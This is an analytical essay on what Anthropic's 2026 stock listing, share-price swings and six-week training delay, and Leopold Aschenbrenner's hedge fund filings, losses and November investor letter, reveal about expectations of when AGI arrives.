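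The two forecasts are compatible, because the one for investors fits the slowest case that Amodei considered plausible. In that case, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions in 2028, when the country of geniuses arrives, and reaches the trillions two years later. The forecast for investors may also be deliberately low, since a company about to list wants a target it can beat, whereas an executive speaking in public may want to impress people. Anthropic's revenue would need to grow by only about 70% a year from its October rate to reach the 2028 figure.

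Anthropic's business plan may be the most revealing part of the prospectus. In Zvi's reading, Anthropic plans to have AI do the work of improving AI, and states that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company that privately thought automated AI research was decades away would be taking a serious legal risk by telling shareholders that its survival depended on it. Anthropic gives no date, but the statement is hard to reconcile with a very long timeline.

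### What the share price can show

Investors changed their minds about Anthropic's value several times in two months. The table's figures come from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), except the value at the offer price of $83 a share, which comes from Khaleej Times. The last three values include shares that employees and others have a right to receive.

| Date in 2026 | Value of Anthropic |
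|---|---|
| Early October, buyers' estimates | Up to $2 trillion |
| Late October, after a company briefing | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
| After 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% | $1.2–1.3 trillion |
| 18 November, offer price | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, highest price | Over $2 trillion |
| 19 November, closing price | $1.8 trillion |

These swings are poor evidence of changes in anyone's AI timeline. The October fall followed news about Anthropic's finances, and the next one followed a fall in the whole market. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) gives other reasons for the swings in AI shares that autumn, including the industry's debts, the prospect of a crackdown by Democrats after the midterm elections and Jensen Huang's sudden departure from Nvidia. On the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50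 and closed 13% lower at $97.17, partly because some buyers sold for a quick profit. The company had sold only about 5% of itself to the public, so a fairly small group of traders set the price for the whole company.

Share prices can also move a long way when investors' forecasts don't change. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year from a company whose profits will grow by 6% a year indefinitely. They'll pay 25 times next year's profit. If they start to want 11%, perhaps because bonds now pay more, they'll pay only 20 times, and the shares fall by a fifth.

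The level of the price is hard to interpret too. Investors might value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion because they are sure it will be a very successful software company, or because they see a 10% chance that it builds AGI and is worth $15 trillion, and expect it to be worth nothing otherwise. A fund that owns the shares could hold either view.

Few people would pay $83 a share for Anthropic if they expected AI to stop improving next year and customers to leave for cheaper rivals. Investors as a group must expect the company to earn far more than it does today, which probably requires better AI.

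If the shares now fall by half, that alone won't show that investors have given up on AGI, because a fall of that size is fairly ordinary after a very large share sale. The financial firm Truist studied 32 such sales, and in more than half of them the shares fell by at least that much at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan. Inferring anything about timelines from the fall would require other evidence, such as a simultaneous disappointment in AI capabilities.

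### The training delay

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

The delay was somewhat surprising, because Zvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. An action that goes beyond what a company has told its shareholders to expect is better evidence of concern than another warning.

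A six-week delay is weaker evidence about when a company expects AGI, because what the company loses on balance by waiting doesn't depend on its timeline in any simple way. A company that expects dangerous AI within a year or two gains more from extra time to prepare, but it also loses more, because six weeks is a large part of the time left and a rival might get there first. A company that expects AGI in 2045 gains less from waiting but can easily spare six weeks. Either company might choose the delay, so Spence's condition for an informative signal isn't clearly met.

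The immediate cost may also be small. Anthropic has to pay for most of its computing whether or not it trains a model, but it has been short of computing for its customers, so it can probably sell some of the capacity freed during those six weeks as ordinary AI services. The greater cost comes later, if the next model is late and customers leave for a better one. Anthropic had just raised about $107 billion, counting a private sale of shares, so it could bear that risk more easily than at any earlier time.

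The company may have had other motives. Besides appealing to customers and regulators, the delay may make its staff happier to stay. The planned security improvements would also protect its most valuable secrets from theft, which is worth doing on any timeline. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company could accept a delay that short for its reputation alone.

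A longer delay would be more informative, especially if Anthropic had said in advance which test results would trigger it. Outsiders could then compare the results with the decision and see how close to danger the company thought it was.

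## The hedge fund Situational Awareness, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him from a research job, Leopold Aschenbrenner published an AI timeline in his essay *Situational Awareness*. Less than five months later, he was trading on it with other people's money through a hedge fund of the same name. He had no professional investing experience, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*. Investors studied the fund's quarterly filings for clues about AI, although the filings list only shares and options, without the predicted dates that the essay gives. In May 2026 some readers took one filing to mean that he had turned against AI, but he probably hadn't.

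### What the essay predicted

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". That isn't a probability, and a reader could take it to mean 20% or 70%. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he thought AI models might do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then, he thought, do a decade's research on algorithms in a year or less. He also expected the US government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

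He was more exact about spending. The essay's chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* gives rough spending forecasts. A training cluster is a group of linked chips that a company uses to build one AI model.

| Year | Cost of the largest training cluster | Its power use | World investment in AI that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts | $150 billion |
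| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

Aschenbrenner thought that a company like Google or Microsoft could reach an annual rate of $100 billion in AI revenue by about 2026. That looks like a good forecast now that Anthropic's rate has reached $81 billion at the end of October, though he had much bigger companies in mind. He also argued that the US should power its data centres with natural gas, and Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a single planned site. His political advice had less effect. He warned against building such data centres in the Gulf, but developers are now building one there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts.

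No share pays out specifically if AGI arrives in 2027, so Aschenbrenner had no direct way to trade on the date. But if companies were about to spend trillions of dollars on data centres, their suppliers would make a lot of money regardless of when AGI arrived. He believed that almost nobody was pricing this in, so he could trade on the spending forecasts instead.

### The holdings, filing by filing

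Managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares and similar securities must list them every quarter on Form 13F. The table's figures up to December 2025 come from a compilation in *Situational Awareness LP* by the blogger kiankyars (2026). The March 2026 figures come from Arkolith's *Situational Awareness LP*, and the June figures from SentiSense's *Situational Awareness* and HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP*. The last row comes from *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, an article on the German site Aktiencheck.

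| End of quarter | Total reported | Share of total in puts | Largest positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $0.25 billion | 0% | Marvell (chips), Vistra (power) |
| March 2025 | $1.0 billion | 0% | Calls on Intel |
| June 2025 | $2.1 billion | 27% | Puts on a fund of chip shares, calls on Intel |
| September 2025 | $4.1 billion | 21% | Calls on Intel, shares in CoreWeave (computing rental) |
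| December 2025 | $5.5 billion | 0.2% | Shares in Bloom Energy (fuel cells), calls on CoreWeave |
| March 2026 | $13.7 billion | 62% | Puts on a fund of chip shares and on Nvidia |
| June 2026 | $20.2 billion | About 0% | Shares in Sandisk and Micron (memory chips) |
| September 2026 | $1.6 billion | 0% | Shares in SharonAI (computing rental), calls on Bloom Energy |

The first filing listed only six companies, mostly in power and cooling. Later the fund invested in Bitcoin mining companies, whose sites already had the electricity connections that data centres need. As kiankyars reads the filings, the fund was betting on shortages in the AI build-out rather than on AI companies in general. That matches the essay, where Aschenbrenner called power probably the tightest constraint on supply.

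Some positions lasted, such as the calls on 20,237,400 Intel shares that appear in all four filings for 2025. The puts appeared in some filings but not others, and in March 2026 they suddenly made up most of the total.

### How to read $8.5 billion of puts

The March filing listed puts on $2.0 billion of a chip-stock fund, $1.6 billion of Nvidia, $1.1 billion of Oracle and about $1 billion each of Broadcom and AMD. Including smaller positions, the puts came to $8.5 billion. Arkolith labels them all "bearish". In *Local Awareness*, eferix reported that observers thought the filing didn't fit Aschenbrenner's usual style, and asked whether he had lost the plot. eferix also seems to have mistaken the filing's total of more than $13 billion for money the fund had made.

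That total counts options at their notional value, which is the value of the shares they refer to, not money that anyone had. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), the SEC, the stock-market regulator, tells managers to describe an option mostly by those shares. A fund therefore reports a put on $1 billion of Nvidia shares as $1 billion, whatever it paid for the put. The form doesn't give the price at which the holder may sell or the date the option expires.

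Michael Burry's puts show how large the difference can be. Burry, who became famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thought companies were overspending on AI. His firm's filing for September 2025 listed puts on $912 million of shares in the software company Palantir. After news reports treated this as the size of his bet, he explained on X that he had paid $9.2 million, or 1% of the reported figure. He had bought 50,000 contracts, each covering 100 shares, at $1.84 a share. Palantir was trading at about $180, and the puts let him sell at $50 in 2027, so they would be worth something at expiry only if the shares had fallen by more than 70%. If Situational Awareness paid between 1% and 10% of the notional value for its puts, they cost between $85 million and $850 million.

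Burry's filing for that quarter also listed puts on $187 million of Nvidia shares. Situational Awareness reported puts on $299 million of Nvidia shares on the same date. Both investors therefore held the same kind of option on Nvidia, although Burry expected AI spending to disappoint and Aschenbrenner had called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible.

The form's omissions matter even more. Managers don't report short sales or options they have sold, or subtract them from the shares they own. They also leave out private companies and shares that trade only on foreign exchanges. Situational Awareness had large holdings in the memory makers SK Hynix, in South Korea, and Kioxia, in Japan, and a private stake in Anthropic. kiankyars compared the $5.5 billion in the December 2025 filing with the $9.3 billion of gross assets that the fund's adviser reported in March, and estimated that the public could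 see about 60% of the portfolio. That is probably too high, because the $5.5 billion included $1.6 billion of calls at notional value. The shares alone came to 42% of gross assets.

The positions missing from the filing can change the meaning of the puts. Suppose a fund pays $850 million for puts on $8.5 billion of chip shares, with the right to sell at today's price. If the shares fall by 30%, the puts pay $2.55 billion, for a profit of $1.7 billion. If the shares rise by 30%, the puts expire worthless and the fund loses the $850 million. Its filing will look the same whether it holds no other chip shares or billions of dollars' worth in Seoul and Tokyo.

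| Chip shares held abroad | Result if chip shares fall 30% | Result if they rise 30% | The fund's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.7 billion profit | $0.85 billion loss | Bearish |
| $4.25 billion | $0.43 billion profit | $0.43 billion profit | Neutral, but expects a big move |
| $15 billion | $2.8 billion loss | $3.65 billion profit | Bullish |

The bullish fund owns the puts as insurance. A fund might also buy puts on Nvidia while holding shares in memory makers because it thinks memory will do better, whatever happens to the whole industry. The March filing suggests something more complicated than a plain bet against chips, since the fund held both puts and calls on Micron and on TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips. On the day the filing came out, the newsletter *New Situational Awareness LP 13F filing* (2026), from Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker, carried an analysis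 by Anthropic's Claude that described the portfolio as more explicitly hedged, which was a more careful reading than Arkolith's label.

The filing also showed the fund's positions at the end of the quarter, which were 48 days old when it came out on 18 May. Managers have 45 days to file. The fund could have sold every put by the time the filing appeared.

Its returns suggest that it wasn't betting against AI hardware for long, if it ever was. It had gained 270% after fees by the end of May and 439% by the end of June. Judging by the values in the two filings, Micron's share price rose from about $340 to about $1,160 between March and June, so a fund that was mainly short of chip shares would have lost heavily. Almost none of the puts remained in the 30 June filing, which listed $5.6 billion of Micron shares and $1.3 billion of TSMC. The fund may still have been bearish for a few weeks around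 the end of March, because the filings show only what it held at the end of each quarter.

Information about short positions should improve in 2028, when large managers will have to start reporting them to the SEC every month. Toppan Merrill's *Navigating the new SEC Form SHO* (2024) describes the requirement's two-year postponement.

### The collapse in July

By the end of June the fund was probably worth about $30 billion, the figure in Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’*. The fund had roughly $10 billion left after losing 67%, which implies about $30 billion before the loss. Many reports say $45 billion, but that figure seems to include borrowed money.

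In July AI hardware shares fell sharply, as traders worried that companies were spending too much on AI for too little return. The fund began the month with $1.60 of shares and $1 of short positions for each dollar of its own capital, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*. Short positions gain when shares fall, but SK Hynix and Kioxia, which the fund owned, fell by 55–65%, while Micron, which it had sold short, fell by only about 30%. For every $100 it owned of the first two and $100 it had sold short of Micron, it would have lost about $60 and made back $30. It had also bet against software and outsourcing companies that it expected AI to hurt, and some of those shares rose by as much as 50%. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a mocking account that draws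 on the fund's letter, adds that the fund's puts were on the shares that fell least.

The short position in Micron is odd because the fund's filing for 30 June listed Micron shares as its second-largest holding. The fund may already have had a larger short position through private contracts with banks, or it may have switched to a short position in July. Either way, someone who relied on the filing would have expected the fund to lose money if Micron's share price fell.

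The press gave a much higher figure for borrowing than the letter did. Aktiencheck's article mentions about four dollars of shares for each dollar of capital, and *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a report that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of capital. These numbers may describe a later date than the letter's figure. The fund's long and short positions added up to $2.60 per dollar of capital at the start of July, and by 22 July it had lost 31%. If the two sides had contributed equally to the loss and the fund had sold nothing, its positions would still have totalled $2.60, but with only 69 cents of capital behind them, or about $3.80 per dollar.

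The banks that had lent to the fund demanded more collateral, so it sold shares, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what it owned and sold those shares short, betting that it would have to sell more. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run. According to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026), he wrote to clients on 24 July, when the fund was already in trouble, that this was a particularly good time to add money.

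On 30 July Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of the fund's listed shares for more than 10% below their market value. Mint puts the sale at about $16 billion, so the discount cost the fund at least $1.6 billion. According to Aktiencheck, the shares rose by 20% or more that day. The fund repaid its loans and closed its short positions. It kept its stake in Anthropic after a plan to sell $3.5 billion of it fell through.

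It ended the third quarter down 65%, but it was still up 88.5% for the year. The two figures are consistent, as IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* explains, because $100 that grows by 439% and then shrinks by 65% becomes

$100 × 5.39 × 0.35 = $189.

A client who had joined on 1 July instead would have had $35 left, although both clients had backed the same man with the same AI timeline.

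### Limits to arbitrage

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained such failures in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). They considered traders who know that a price is wrong but invest other people's money. The price may move further from the true value before it corrects. Clients see only the losses and can't tell bad luck from bad judgement, so they withdraw their money. The traders then have to sell when the price is furthest below the true value.

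Suppose a manager knows that a share priced at $50 will be worth $100 in two years. She invests $100 million of her clients' money and gets 2 million shares. The price first falls to $30, and the clients withdraw half of what is left, so she sells 1 million shares for $30 million. When the price reaches $100, the other million shares are worth $100 million. Her clients end up with $130 million instead of the $200 million they would have had by waiting.

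Borrowing makes this much worse. If she had also borrowed $200 million, she would have owned 6 million shares. At $30 they would have been worth $180 million, less than the debt, and her lenders would have sold them long before the price recovered. An unhedged fund with $4 of shares per dollar of capital loses everything if prices fall by 25%. With $1.60 of shares per dollar, it loses everything if prices fall by 62.5%.

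Burry nearly met the same fate with his most famous trade. He began betting against mortgage bonds in 2005 and lost money in 2006, and his clients tried to leave. He refused to release the money tied up in the trade, an option Aschenbrenner didn't have with his banks, and the trade made a fortune in 2007. In autumn 2025 Burry gave up managing other people's money, telling clients that his view of what shares were worth had not matched market prices for some time.

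The theory fits part of what happened to Situational Awareness. The jump in prices on the day of the sale suggests that forced selling had pushed them too low. But it's much less clear that the fund had valued the shares correctly, since many AI hardware shares fell steeply again in October, when the fund was no longer borrowing. An investor with the same shares and no debt would have survived July but could still have lost a lot of money by November.

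The losses aren't good evidence against his AI timeline either, because AI kept improving quickly while the shares fell. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* points out that Anthropic's shares fell after one of its researchers announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Aschenbrenner blamed the way he had built the fund rather than his view of AI, but he conceded to clients that being too early amounts to being wrong. That is true for an investor with debts, but a forecaster who says 2027 when the answer is 2029 has made a fairly small mistake.

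Forced sales also affect how well market prices reflect investors' beliefs. Aschenbrenner had about three times as much money behind his opinion in June as in August, so his opinion had much more influence on the price of AI shares in June, even though he hadn't learned anything in between that made AGI less likely.

### How much of the money was his?

According to the adviser's March 2026 filing, the adviser and people connected to it owned about 4% of the fund, and outside investors owned the rest. By then, 93 investors had put $1.76 billion into the main fund. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Most of the money at risk therefore belonged to other people, but Syz Group's *The 25 year old who bet on AI's infrastructure* reports that Aschenbrenner had invested nearly all of his own wealth.

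Fees make the manager's side of such a bet more attractive. Hedge funds commonly keep about 20% of their clients' profits. At that rate, if a fund makes $100, insiders who own 4% of it get $4 on their own money and $19.20 in fees. If it loses $100, they lose $4. On an even bet, where the fund gains or loses the same amount, they expect to come out ahead whenever

p × $23.20 > (1 − p) × $4,

which is true if the chance of winning, p, is above about 15%. A client, who keeps only $80 of a $100 gain but bears all of a $100 loss, needs a chance above about 56%.

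Real managers have reasons to be more careful than that. Most funds can't charge for new profits until they have made up earlier losses, and a manager who loses two thirds of his clients' money may never raise more. Aschenbrenner also owned more than half of the advisory firm, so closing the fund would have cost him years of future fees. Even so, the $30 billion mostly reflects how much his clients trusted him and how well the fund had done, rather than how confident he was in a date.

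### The November letter

Aschenbrenner sent investors a 167-page letter on 24 November. It contains several forecasts with deadlines, reported by Mint, IBTimes UK and Freedom Bunker.

| Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Claude does 95% of Anthropic's research work | November 2027 |
| Leading AI labs' combined revenue passes $1 trillion a year | End of 2027 |
| Anthropic's revenue alone reaches $1.2 trillion a year, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions | End of 2027 |
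| Superintelligence arrives, unless governments ban it | 2028 |

The revenue figures are annual rates at the end of 2027, so they aren't directly comparable with a full year's revenue. Still, they are far above the roughly $130 billion that most analysts expect for Anthropic in all of 2027. Accountants will be able to check them early in 2028. The forecast about research is harder to check, because Anthropic would have to decide what counts as 95% of the work.

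The fund's filing for 30 September came out eight days before the letter and shows much less. It lists nine positions worth $1.58 billion. Two thirds of that was the notional value of calls, and the remaining $533 million was shares, in a fund of about $10 billion. *65 Prozent Verlust* (Stephan, 2026) reports that roughly half of the fund's assets were in Anthropic. The filing left out that stake because Anthropic hadn't yet listed.

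Most of the positions it did show soon lost value. In October, SharonAI fell by 58%, the data-centre company IREN by 41% and the cloud provider Nebius by 35%, according to Business Standard. The fund could have lost less than these falls suggest, because it may have sold some positions in time and a call can't lose more than it cost. It could also have lost more, because a call can lose its whole value when the shares fall by a third.

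Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund would never again take a risk that could destroy it, even if he was completely wrong. He has stopped short selling and borrowing for now, but Sen reports in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* that he expects to resume both at lower levels.

The letter is also, in effect, an advertisement. In September the fund owned about a fifth of SharonAI's main class of shares. After the letter circulated, SharonAI's price rose by more than 50%. If the fund still held all of its shares, worth perhaps $165 million after the autumn's falls, the rise added about $80 million to their value. Aschenbrenner also has a personal tie to Anthropic, the company he praises most, because his wife is chief of staff to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He may still be sincere, but the financial stake that leads people to follow him also gives him a reason to persuade them.

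### What the filings said about AI dates

Aschenbrenner's published timeline hardly changed in two and a half years. In 2024 he thought AI might do an AI researcher's work by 2027, and in November 2026 he expected it to do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. But within six months, puts rose from almost none of his reported holdings to 62% and fell back to zero. Someone who inferred his timeline from the filings would have concluded that he lost confidence in AI in the spring and regained it by the summer.

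The filings would probably have looked much the same if he had expected AGI in 2035, since data-centre spending could beat investors' expectations even if AGI were a decade away. The form didn't include the expiry dates of his options, and even those would only have shown when he expected share prices to move.

A bearish position on Nvidia also wouldn't have shown whether the fund expected superintelligence soon. Aschenbrenner argues in the letter that superintelligent AI could erode the advantages of Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, and that Nvidia will eventually be worth little. On that view, someone who expects superintelligence soon has a reason to buy puts on Nvidia, and so does someone like Burry who expects the spending boom to end badly.

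The filings do add evidence that he meant what he wrote about spending. Within months of publishing the essay, he had put his clients' money, and most of his own, into companies that would profit if he was right. The filings also show that he thought other investors were underestimating certain shortages, mainly of power at the end of 2024 and of memory chips by the middle of 2026. The essay had already named both as bottlenecks and given dated estimates of the whole build-out's cost.

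The next filing, for 31 December 2026, is due by 16 February and should be the first to include Anthropic. It will show how many shares the fund kept after the listing, which may indicate how Aschenbrenner rates Anthropic at its new price. It will not show when he expects superintelligence, so the letter will remain the source for that.
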